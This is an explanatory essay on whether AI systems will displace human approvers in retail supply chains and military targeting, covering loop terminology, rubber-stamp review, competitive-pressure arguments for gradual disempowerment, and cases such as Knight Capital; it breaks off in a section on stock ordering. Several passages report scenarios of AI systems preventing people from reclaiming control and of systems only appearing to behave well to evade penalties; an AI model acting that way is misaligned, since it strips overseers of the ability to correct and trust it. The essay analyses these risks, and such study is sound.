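# Whether AI systems will displace human decision-makers in commercial supply chains and military kill chains

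## Decision chains and the people who can stop them

A supply chain is the sequence of firms, vehicles and warehouses that brings a product from its maker to its buyers. A kill chain is the military sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Each is also a chain of decisions, in which the next step does not happen until someone places an order, releases a delivery or authorises a strike. A gatekeeper is a person who must approve a step before the chain can continue, and who can refuse.

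Companies and armed forces now use software to assist the people who can stop a decision, and sometimes to replace them. Retailers use it to forecast sales and draft orders, and armed forces use it to sort images and rank possible targets. Much the same pressures of speed, volume and cost drive its use in both settings, but the stakes, time limits and laws are very different. Whether software will displace these people depends on what they do now and on what counts as displacement.

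### From forecast to shelf

A crate of chilled chicken on its way to a supermarket is an invented example. Companies divide the work differently, but the order of the steps is typical.

A retailer's supply decisions begin with a forecast. A planner at head office settles how many packs one shop will probably sell on Friday, and can reject the software's figure if she knows, say, that roadworks will close the street outside. A buyer then decides how many packs to order, and the manager who controls the budget can refuse the order. The buyer also picks the supplier, usually from an approved list. The technical manager who inspects factories can strike one off that list, and the supplier can decline the business. A haulier's dispatcher assigns a refrigerated lorry, and the driver can refuse to load if the trailer is too warm.

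At the depot, a quality controller checks the temperature record, the packaging and the date, then decides whether to release the crate to the shops, hold it or reject it. Finally, the shop's staff put the packs on the shelf, and the manager can still remove them.

Most refusals along this route cost money, and another order the next day can correct a mistake. A mistaken release can't be corrected this way, because nobody can recall a meal that a customer has already eaten. The power to refuse is also spread across several companies with different interests, and the driver, for example, works for the haulier rather than the buyer.

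### From find to assess

*JP 3-60* (2018), the joint targeting doctrine of the US armed forces, sets out six steps for dealing with a target that comes up during operations, such as a truck-mounted missile launcher: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, intelligence staff detect something and decide whether to treat it as a potential target. They can also keep looking, pass it to slower, deliberate planning, discard it, or enter it on the no-strike list. In the fix step, they point more sensors at the potential target to establish what it is, exactly where it is and how long it will stay vulnerable. An analyst who cannot positively identify it holds up all the later steps. In the track step, operators keep it in view. If they lose it, they normally have to repeat the fix step, and the commander's priorities determine whether they keep their sensors or give them up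 to a more urgent target.

The step called "target" contains the main decision. Operations staff validate the truck by checking that striking it would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when force is permissible), and that no other restriction protects it. Others estimate the likely harm to civilians and choose a weapon. Then a commander, or someone acting on the commander's guidance, approves or refuses the engagement. If the expected harm exceeds a set limit, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The doctrine rules out deciding such cases "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

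In the engage step, a crew must receive and understand the order. Identification continues throughout, so new information can still stop the attack. After the attack, staff assess the damage, and if they confirm a miss, a commander may authorise another strike.

The sequence leaves less room for review than it appears to on paper. Under the same doctrine, a single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". For fleeting targets, commanders should make as many decisions as possible in advance. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns that with less planning time, crews may attack with less thought given to matters such as fuse settings or the direction of approach. Time pressure had already reduced the human steps without AI, and had done so within a single hierarchy,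 where the person who refuses an order and the person who gave it usually answer to the same commander.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms usually describe a person's place in an automated process. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no person approves the particular action or can stop the system once it is running. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, reserves this last arrangement for situations in which humans lack the expertise, local knowledge or reaction time to respond well.

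Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish more clearly between "in" and "on" the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if they can redirect a process that would otherwise run to its end. An older scale of automation places a computer that acts if the human approves next to one that acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role differs in kind between the two. For example, if a buyer is off sick, an order that needs his approval waits, while an order that he may cancel before noon goes out at noon.

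These labels are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India (2026) points out in an explainer on autonomous weapons, and how much control a person really has depends on the system's design and use. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that writers use "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without examining what the oversight consists of, much as companies use green language to make a product sound clean. The phrase guarantees little under Baum and Laux's own definition, which counts a compulsory sign-off as "in the loop" however routine it has become.

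### Software that advises and weapons that select

A decision-support system gathers, ranks or recommends options and leaves the decision to a person. The forecasting software at the supermarket is a decision-support system if a buyer still places the order. Military versions combine data such as satellite images, sensor readings and phone signals, and give commanders analyses and recommendations.

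The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, defines an autonomous weapon system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. Its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar signature, and a match with a general "target profile" triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. The definition does not require AI, and a landmine meets it. A drone does not meet it merely because it flies itself. The definition also excludes decision-support systems and missiles that lock on to a target a person has already picked.

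An autonomous weapon can still have a human "on the loop", meaning an operator who supervises it in real time and can intervene. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons have one, including the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles. Someone who has laid a mine and walked away is out of the loop, because they can no longer intervene.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, distinguishes the two kinds of system by the decision people make. An autonomous weapon carries out a general decision that people made beforehand ("attack radars of this type in this area"), and operates only in the execution phase. Decision support systems can be used in almost any phase, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage, and a person makes the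 particular decision. A false identification by an autonomous weapon therefore leads directly to an attack unless something prevents it, while one by a decision support system does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it.

The same machine can require a human decision or act without one, depending on its settings. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. An operator decides whether to engage the target in manual mode, but the system engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode. A retailer can make the same change by ticking a box that sends orders without review, and neither change requires new equipment.

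### Two kinds of displacement

Formal displacement happens when an organisation stops requiring a person's approval. Ticking the retailer's box is a clear example. Formal displacement leaves traces that an outsider with access can find, such as a changed procedure or setting.

Effective displacement is less visible because the procedure looks the same as before. A person still approves, but the outcome would almost always be the same without that person. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how this can happen when the operator remains responsible for the final decision but the system redistributes attention and confidence in ways that shape the judgement.

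Approval rates are a poor measure of what a human reviewer contributes. If software drafts 500 orders and five contain a serious mistake, a careful buyer refuses those five and approves 99 per cent, while a buyer who has stopped reading approves them all. Their approval rates differ by only one percentage point, although the first buyer stopped every serious mistake and the second stopped none. A better test is to compare what happens with and without the person when the recommendation is wrong. Baum and Laux make the related point that supervisors who watch and do nothing still matter if they would have stopped a defective output.

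*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs in order to stop a decision chain: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Each can be turned into a question that tests a gatekeeper at work.

A person who monitors a decision needs legal authority to stop it, which means that the law, the contract or the chain of command must entitle them to refuse.

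The gatekeeper needs independent information to check the recommendation against. Baum and Laux note that, of two people in identical positions, one may form a judgement independently of the system and the other through it. Without a separate source, the gatekeeper has no way to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have raised doubt.

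People who can stop a decision need enough time to review it. How much they have depends partly on the minutes available divided by the number of decisions due. When the volume gets high, approval turns into rubber-stamping, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

A human overseer needs the practical ability to refuse without penalty. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. A milder version is a form on which the overseer must justify in writing every decision to reject or change the system's recommendation, but not a decision to approve it. People seem to notice when they have no meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without one felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

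All four tests can be met to different degrees, but a gatekeeper who clearly fails any one of them is not a decision-maker in practice. The tests don't cover whether the gatekeeper intends to do the job properly. If a gatekeeper passes all four but doesn't care, the organisation has a bad decision-maker rather than none. The tests are also narrower than "meaningful human control", the moral demand that people have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it.

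### Who made the decision?

Every Monday a buyer receives 500 draft orders and has half an hour before the suppliers' deadline. She approves them all with one click. No order goes out without that click, so she is in the loop, and she has full authority to refuse. But she has 3.6 seconds per order, and her screen shows only quantities from the same forecast as the orders. If she holds the batch, shelves go empty and she has to explain why.

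She decided to send Monday's batch, and she might well stop a batch if the total looked absurd. But no person decided that one shop should get forty crates rather than twenty-five. Baum and Laux observe that whether someone is in the loop depends on which process is meant, and here she is in the loop for the batch but not for the single order. The retailer could improve this by having the software flag the dozen strangest orders for her to review. She would then decide those orders herself, although whoever wrote the flagging rule would have determined which ones she saw.

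Suppose an officer approves a ranked list of thirty targets. If he can open the underlying images and reports, has an hour for each target and works for a commander who accepts refusals, then he has made thirty decisions with the system's help. The ranking still influenced those decisions, because a system that prioritises targets affects which ones the user sees and concentrates on, as Blanchard and Bruun note.

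Suppose an officer reviewing a list of proposed targets sees a score and a map for each, and has a few minutes for the whole list. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes someone who launches an attack solely on a system's output as "a human rubber stamp". The ICRC also holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination. So the law treats the decision as the officer's, even where his presence did not change the outcome.

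The hurried version is plausible. Vision of Humanity (2026), a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that US exercises with the Maven Smart System, which recommends strike options to officers, led to a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. That is one every 3.6 seconds, the same as for the buyer, but the goal is for a whole operation. If twenty people shared the work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds.

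A year ago, an engineer at the depot set the system to release any crate straight to the shops if its temperature had stayed below a certain limit. This morning the system released a crate without anyone looking at it. The engineer may have had all the authority, information and time she needed to choose a sensible limit, but she knew nothing about this crate and could not have refused it. The displacement is formal because the approval step no longer exists.

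She and the managers who adopted her limit set the rule, but nobody decided this particular case. Baum and Laux treat limits set in advance as a separate kind of control, which governs what the system may do rather than whether a particular output was acceptable. On their account, it counts as human involvement only if people can inspect the results and revise the limits. If the depot has since taken on a more perishable product and nobody has revisited the settings, the outcome reflects very little of her judgement.

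Anyone who activates an autonomous weapon is in the same position, with a target profile in place of the temperature limit. The ICRC concludes that these users must assess beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and period of its operation, allowing for foreseeable changes. This assessment is demanding, and it is their only chance to exercise judgement unless they stay on the loop.

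### Losing a job and losing a decision

The buyer in the first case still has her job, salary, title and password, but she no longer decides each order. The reverse can also happen. If the depot dismisses five of its six quality controllers, and the sixth reviews only the doubtful crates, with good information, enough time and the freedom to reject them, five people have lost their jobs but a human still decides the hard cases.

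Staff numbers are therefore weak evidence of who decides. In the exercises that Vision of Humanity describes, twenty soldiers with the Maven system handled a targeting workload that had taken 2,000 personnel during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The reduction in staff would be the same whether those soldiers weighed each strike or approved it without scrutiny.

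## The argument that competition will remove the human step

Staff numbers don't settle who decides, but several writers on AI risk expect competition to settle it. On their account, firms and armed forces will take people out of their decision chains because rivals are doing so, and even organisations that would prefer to keep their gatekeepers will have to follow. The argument has four premises:

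1. Machines come to do the gatekeeper's step at least as well as a person, and more cheaply.
2. Waiting for a person costs more than the person's judgement is worth.
3. Organisations that keep the person lose to those that do not.
4. Skills and fallbacks then decay, so the change is hard to reverse.

If machines decide as well as people and delay is damaging, an organisation has a reason to drop its human gatekeepers. Even organisations that see good reasons to keep them face this pressure, because they could lose to rivals, and people's loss of skills then makes the change last. The argument can hold even if some of its premises are only partly true. For example, a machine that decides slightly worse than a person could still displace that person if it is much faster and nobody notices its mistakes until later.

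### How the argument developed

Christiano (2019) makes an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like*, which predicts that machine learning will make organisations much better at pursuing what they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, than what people care about, such as useful products or actual safety. Human reasoning gradually loses influence to strategies that machines refine by trial and error. Some countries may slow this process, but they "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), did not consider this failure the most likely outcome, and wrote in the discussion under the essay that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

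Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, illustrates the idea of falling behind with a story about firms. Technology companies sell an assistant that recommends business decisions, and managers discover that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that make little use of it fall behind. The automated companies close deals faster, trade increasingly with one another, and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Banks run by people are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies. In another version, the banks automate themselves, and countries with strict rules either loosen those rules or lose significance. Critch varies the story to show that the ending doesn't depend on who automates first. If he is right, persuading one company to keep its managers achieves little, because another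 company takes its place.

Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), applied the same reasoning to the AI systems themselves. He argues that companies must rely more on AI to stay competitive, and that the systems they copy most will be those that achieve their goals with little human intervention. Companies would then make fewer copies of a system that keeps stopping to ask for permission. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on that paper, describes strong pressures to replace people with AI, hand over control and reduce oversight despite the possible harm.

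*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) widened the subject from firms to the economy, culture and the state. It quotes a passage by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that describes two pressures. Institutions automate to work faster internally, and they also prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals go through sooner. The second pressure matters a great deal in a supply chain, where a supplier short of stock may serve a retailer whose software confirms in a second before one whose buyer confirms hours later, even if the two retailers hardly compete.

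*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the argument to both commerce and war in a passage on the "erosion of control". It argues that anyone who refuses to let AI guide decisions falls behind competitors who accept it. Once AI-run operations set the pace, keeping up takes still more AI, until the systems manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and governments come to depend on automated defence because a force without it would be outmatched. In this account, control erodes through small decisions that each save some time or money, without anyone seizing power. Yet the paper also urges states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and lists human control over AI-assisted command as a problem that still needs work, so it evidently assumes that the pressure leaves room for choice.

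These texts present arguments and scenarios, and none measures how often firms or armies lost because they kept human decision-makers. They also borrow from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for all assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Each premise needs to be tested separately, and for particular decisions.

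### Whether a machine can do the step as well

Claiming that software decides "at least as well" as a person requires a standard. A retailer can compare Friday's forecast with Friday's sales, and human performance at ordering stock is often poor. Players of the Beer Game, a classroom ordering exercise, regularly turn a small change in demand into large swings. But nobody can check the next morning whether a commander was right to think a military advantage was worth the expected harm to civilians. Christiano's distinction applies here because software may outperform the gatekeeper on everything the organisation measures and add nothing on the rest. An organisation that looks only at its measurements will then conclude that the software is better.

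In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay dispute the argument's premise. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as how many packs a shop will sell or whether a shape in an image is a launcher. Judgement determines what the possible outcomes are worth. AI makes prediction easier, and when one input to a decision becomes easier to get, the inputs used with it become more valuable. They expect automation to work where data is good and the aim is clear, as in much of logistics, but they expect commanders to have more judging to do where data is poor or people disagree about the aim.

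Lindsay develops the point in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. A baker who sells cheaper bread takes customers from other bakers, but also increases the demand for butter and jam. Computers likewise created work for the people who had to design, repair and regulate them. Commercial AI also depends on plentiful data, many chances to train, and institutions that enforce rules, all of which war tends to destroy. The article discusses David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Parnas argued that the software would depend on guesses about enemy weapons and decoys, and that nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war. Military software usually became reliable because people repaired it in the field, sometimes after flying out to ships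 by helicopter, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, disagree. In *Beyond Intuition*, a podcast from the college's online journal, War Room, they call the belief that human intuition is superior and indispensable "a dangerous assumption that is unjustified by the facts". Their objection has some force, because evidence that software performs badly in war does not show that frightened and exhausted people perform well. A long war would also supply data that software lacks in a short one.

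The economic objection has a larger gap. Goldfarb and Lindsay give good reasons to think that human judgement will become more valuable somewhere in the chain, but that need not be at the approval step. It could be where people set the rules beforehand, as the depot engineer does with her temperature limit. Judgement can gain value there because software applies it to thousands of cases.

A fair test of the premise would give software and experienced human decision-makers the same real cases and compare their decisions with what happened. The cases would have to include road closures, faulty sensors and, for targeting, an enemy who tries to deceive, because results from ordinary weeks would be weak evidence. If software matched people on those cases too, the premise would be strong. It would fail for any decision where software consistently did worse when conditions changed, or where informed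 people could not agree on what counted as a good result.

### Whether the person is worth waiting for

The value of a review depends on how often the software goes wrong, how often the reviewer notices, and how much damage that prevents. Leaving aside sound recommendations that the reviewer refuses by mistake, a review pays for itself when

*e* × *q* × *L* > *W* + *D*

where *e* is the share of recommendations with a serious mistake, *q* the share of those mistakes that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss that each catch prevents, *W* the cost of the reviewer's time and *D* the cost of the delay.

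Suppose that one order in 100 contains a serious mistake, that a buyer who reviews every order catches half of these mistakes, and that each catch saves £400. Her review is worth an average of £2 an order. If she earns £24 an hour and spends ten minutes on each order, the review costs £4, plus the cost of any delay, so the retailer has a reason to stop it. If each catch saves £4,000, the review is worth £20 and should continue. If better software then makes a serious mistake only once in 1,000 orders, her review is worth a tenth as much, even though she still catches half of the mistakes.

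Whether the premise holds depends largely on whose losses are counted. A retailer counts refunds and lost customers, but may not count a customer's illness unless the law makes it pay. A missed target harms an armed force at once, while a mistaken strike harms people outside it. The premise can therefore seem true when an organisation counts only its own losses, even if it is false when everyone's losses are counted. Liability and discipline can increase the organisation's own losses when it harms others.

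Reviewers have less time for each recommendation as the software produces more of them. Twenty reviewers who each work 480 minutes a day can spend 9.6 minutes on each of 1,000 daily recommendations. If the software produces 10,000 a day, they have about 58 seconds for each. Giving each one ten minutes would take about 208 reviewers. These figures are generous because they don't account for breaks, meetings or difficult cases.

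Queues form even before the work exceeds the reviewers' capacity. Suppose one reviewer takes ten minutes on average to review a case, and cases arrive at random every twelve minutes on average. She has spare time overall, but the average wait is 50 minutes, according to the standard formula for a simple queue with random review times. If cases arrive every ten and a half minutes, the average wait rises to 200 minutes. A manager who sees a three-hour queue and a reviewer with a few idle minutes will probably blame the reviewer.

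The organisation can hire, shorten each review, review fewer cases or produce fewer recommendations. Reviewing fewer cases may stop more mistakes than shortening each review. At ten minutes each, the twenty reviewers can examine 960 of the 10,000 recommendations. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 contain serious mistakes, that a filter places 70 of those among the 960, and that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes in the cases they examine. They would stop 56 mistakes. If they instead spent 58 seconds on every recommendation and caught 20 per cent of the mistakes, they would stop only 20. But a filter no better than chance would pass them about ten mistakes, of which they would catch about eight. These numbers are invented, but they show that the value of selective review depends on the filter. Even with a good filter, 9,040 recommendations would go ahead without a person judging the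 particular case.

The option to produce fewer recommendations gets little attention. A retailer needs a certain number of orders to fill its shelves, but in military targeting somebody sets how strong a match the software must find before it proposes a target, and that threshold partly determines how many targets it proposes.

In recent economic models of chained tasks, whether a person keeps a step depends on its place in the chain as well as on the person's skill. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer, John Horton and colleagues, models work as a sequence of steps, some of which AI can carry out in an unbroken run. Breaking the run takes time, because a person has to take over, check and hand back. In a simplified example with invented figures, a quality controller at a depot improves the result by £1 a crate, and each handover between software and a person costs 60p. If software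 does the steps before and after hers, keeping her costs £1.20 in handovers, so the depot automates her step even though she is the better judge. If people do the next step anyway, only one handover remains, so the depot keeps her.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb describe an opposing force in *O-Ring Automation*. Their model multiplies the quality of the steps together, so one bad step spoils the product however good the rest are. When machines take over some steps, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better, which can make the remaining human work more valuable. The two models suggest that a human step is most likely to survive where it protects an expensive result, sits next to other human work, or receives the time that automation frees elsewhere. If the worker had to review ten times as many recommendations, they would use up that time and the effect would disappear.

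An organisation could test the premise by recording what its reviewers catch, what damage their delay causes and what happens when they are absent. The reviewers need adequate time during the trial, because a test that gives them 58 seconds measures hurried review and reveals little about human judgement. The premise would hold for the decision being tested only if well-resourced reviewers still prevented less damage than their delay caused, including losses to outsiders.

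### Overload in the kill chain

The military version of the argument concerns what officers do when they have too many decisions to make. Hill and Gerras (2024) set it out in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, the second of three essays for War Room. Copies of the essay carry different dates, including 9 September 2026, but War Room dates the series to September 2024. Its archive gives 19 September for the concluding essay, by Gerras and Hill, so the second came out earlier that month.

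The title refers to a scene in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps accelerating. When they can't keep up, they hide chocolates in their mouths, clothes and hats. The supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates, so she tells her colleague to speed up the belt. A cleared backlog can similarly mislead a commander into thinking that people are keeping up with the work.

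Hill and Gerras argue against the belief that people working with AI will outperform either alone. They grant for the sake of argument that people have abilities that machines lack, but deny that adding a person must improve a fast system. More sensors, unmanned weapons and networks create more decisions to make, at a pace the decision-maker does not set. Each delay leaves the next recommendation further out of date. Overloaded officers can look for help, give up or improvise. Help is scarce when everyone is overloaded, and military culture discourages giving up, so they improvise.

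Some will bundle decisions, approving many small recommendations at once, as the buyer does when she sends 500 orders with a click. Hill and Gerras observe that an officer who does this is really on the loop, even if the armed forces still describe the officer as in it. Others will defer to the machine without the checks that procedure requires, as a user of Lavender, Israel's target-recommendation system, reportedly did. Others will change the settings without permission. They might mark urgent decisions as routine, extend deadlines, replace detailed information with summaries, or let the system handle more cases by itself. That last change is formal displacement, carried out by the gatekeeper. People can do any of these things just to keep up with their work, even if they don't believe the machine is better.

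The changes can also harm other units, because a longer deadline at one step delays those waiting for the result. Hill and Gerras cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small errors spread through systems whose parts depend closely on one another. They conclude that military AI which kills without human intervention is "probably inevitable". They add that a machine designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than an officer using a machine designed only to advise. As partial support, they cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which decision-makers regarded job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. This finding concerns hiring and does not show how an officer would regard a target.

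The account of overload is persuasive, and the reviewer arithmetic shows how an honest officer could end up bundling. The claim of inevitability is less well supported. The essay does not measure how often officers improvise, and it assumes that nobody can allow more time for decisions. That is true when a missile is approaching a ship, because the enemy sets the deadline. But when the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, any hurry comes largely from the attacker's own plan. Commanders can also limit how many recommendations reach each officer. Hill and Gerras end the series by calling for robust arms control, which would make little sense if states had no influence over the competition.

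An exercise could test Hill and Gerras's account by sending more recommendations, some of them false, to the same number of staff. If officers bundled more cases, read less and let more errors through, Hill and Gerras would be right about the behaviour. The exercise should then be repeated with a cap on each officer's cases. If errors fell without much loss to the mission, the problem would be the workload rather than the presence of a person.

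### Whether the faster side wins

Even a real advantage may take a long time to drive out competitors. Suppose that two retailers start at the same size, one fully automated and growing by 5 per cent a year, the other slowed by human approvals and growing by 4 per cent. The automated firm would take about 72 years to become twice as large as its rival. If the growth rates were 25 and 5 per cent, it would take about four years. Selection favours the faster firm in both cases, but in the first, management, technology or law would almost certainly change before the 72 years were over. Anyone who argues that competition will remove the human step therefore has to show how large the advantage is, as well as which side has it.

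Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations will adopt AI more slowly than its abilities improve. Firms have to reorganise their work to benefit from it, as factories did over several decades after electric motors arrived. Where mistakes are dangerous, firms also have to satisfy regulators and customers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control without approving every output, through audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They also expect poorly controlled systems to fail commercially because they make too many errors. Their forecast of slow adoption is the claim that events could most easily disprove, and slow adoption would only delay the removal of gatekeepers. Their analysis excludes military AI, so it offers no reassurance about the kill chain.

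Financial markets offer a harder test, because trading firms compete on speed more directly than almost any other business. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, switched on new trading software. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server started running and kept sending orders for customer requests that had already been filled. In about 45 minutes the firm sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and it lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but nobody acted on them. While the faulty orders were going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem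 worse.

Knight had competed on speed and nearly failed within an hour. Investors rescued it, and the next year it merged with Getco, another high-speed trading firm. The case shows that competing on speed does not always succeed, but it gives less support to human approval. The faulty system sent about 1,500 orders a second, too many for any team to review individually. Knight lacked an automatic limit on its total exposure and a rehearsed procedure for shutting the system down. Its poor controls led to the rescue and merger, but competition did not lead firms to bring back a person to approve each trade, and the industry went on trading at machine speed.

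Stock-market circuit breakers show that a rule can limit tempo. Except near the end of the day, the exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, they close for the day. The 7 per cent rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020. Even a pause of a few seconds can help. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic mechanism stopped trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover, according to the joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator.

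A trading halt stops a cautious firm's rivals too, which removes the penalty for caution that the competitive argument depends on, at least for those 15 minutes. People still do not approve each trade, but they have time to find out what is happening and change their instructions. The design of the halt also matters. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, during which it had closed the market early twice. The regulator concluded that investors had rushed to sell as the market neared the threshold for a halt.

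Supply chains could adopt some pauses like those that exchanges impose on trading. A retailer and its suppliers can agree on a daily order deadline that leaves buyers a few hours for review, and a food regulator can require every producer to hold a product until its test results arrive. In war, a commander can slow his own side's strikes but not an enemy's missiles, and there is no equivalent of an exchange that can stop both sides at once. Whether agreements between states could have a similar effect is a separate question.

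*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical reply to Hendrycks, reaches a similar result for AI systems. In its simplest model, people penalise AI systems that act against human interests, and a strong enough penalty lets well-behaved systems spread faster than the others, even if good behaviour puts them at a disadvantage. The result no longer follows if a system can avoid the penalty by only appearing to behave well, or can copy itself through channels that people don't control. Similarly, a law that fined companies for removing the human reviewer would favour those that kept someone just to click "approve" as much as those that kept a good reviewer, unless inspectors could tell the difference.

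Evidence for the premise would be that, among otherwise similar organisations, those that kept a human decision lost customers or battles because of the delay. Evidence against it would be firms that kept such decisions for years in a competitive market without losing customers, especially if customers or insurers paid more for the human check. Wars will provide weaker evidence than markets because there are fewer of them and the two sides differ in many ways besides who approves the strikes.

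### Whether the person can come back

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares dependence on AI with dependence on the power grid, which nobody can shut off without doing enormous harm. Christiano had made a similar point about delegation in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. Once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, he said, they have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop them from taking it back. Eventually almost everyone doing any work, including the AIs, would oppose the change.

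The change can become hard to reverse long before that. If the twenty reviewers remain while the volume of recommendations grows tenfold, the organisation can't return to ten-minute reviews until it finds and trains another 188 people. New buyers used to learn from hundreds of routine orders which suppliers deliver short and which shops exaggerate their needs. When software takes over those orders, new buyers are left with the hardest cases and without that practice. In food supply, manual procedures may disappear along with the staff who knew them, and even a short outage could expose the loss.

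People can lose the ability to perform a step without losing control of the chain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at a higher one. A retailer whose staff can no longer calculate orders by hand may still be able to change its software supplier, set a different target for waste or stop selling a product. The paper also points out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may stop them getting what they want. A shop with empty shelves and nobody who can place an order has lost control in this way.

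AI might also help people to reverse the change. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that halfway situations are unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment further and undo much of the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would lose nearly all control. On that view, recovery depends more on whether the remaining systems still follow instructions than on manual skill, though that is little help to an organisation whose systems are down.

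A depot or headquarters could test the premise by switching the software off for a day each year, without warning, and recording how many decisions its people completed and how good they were. A steady decline in these results, along with a rising cost of restoring the old standard, would support it. The premise would be weaker if people recovered the skill after a few weeks' practice, or if regular drills prevented the decline at modest cost. But drills would take staff away from production, so an organisation under heavy competitive pressure would be tempted to cancel them first.

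## How far commercial supply chains have handed over decisions

The competitive argument is easier to check in commerce than in war, because some retailers automated large parts of their supply chains more than ten years ago. A company can have a person approve each action, have software act and pass only unusual cases to a person, or have people set limits in advance and leave the rest to software. The choice depends heavily on the decision, and automation has gone furthest where each mistake is small and the company learns about it within days.

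### Forecasting demand

Traditional forecasting methods project a product's own past sales forward. Machine-learning models learn from many products at once, so they can make a reasonable guess about a new product's sales by comparing it with older ones. Amazon uses a single such model, which grew out of in-house research in 2018, according to *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, Amazon Science's account of the company's own supply-chain software. Inside Retail (2025) reported that by October 2025 Amazon was forecasting with a transformer, the type of model that also underlies chatbots.

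Amazon's 2018 design, a "quantile" forecaster, estimates a range of possible sales and how likely each level is. Somebody still has to choose a stock level within that range. Suppose a shop loses £1 of profit each time a customer finds the shelf empty, and £3 on each chilled pack it throws away. Under the standard formula, the shop stocks enough to cover demand on 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 per cent, of days, and runs short on the other 75 per cent. If a manager decides that disappointing a customer costs £3, the figure rises to 50 per cent and the software orders more stock. Her judgement has then changed thousands of orders without her approving any particular forecast.

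It is less clear how many companies forecast this way. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, predicts that 70 per cent of large organisations will use AI-based forecasting by 2030. It presents "touchless forecasting", in which planners no longer make frequent manual changes to forecasts, as an opportunity for firms to pursue. Planners would deal only with exceptions, such as a promotion that is missing from the model's data.

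### Ordering stock

Much replenishment software follows an "order-up-to" rule. It sets a target that should last until the next delivery can arrive, subtracts what the shop already has or expects, and orders the difference:

*order* = *target* − (*stock on hand* + *stock on the way* − *orders still unfilled*)

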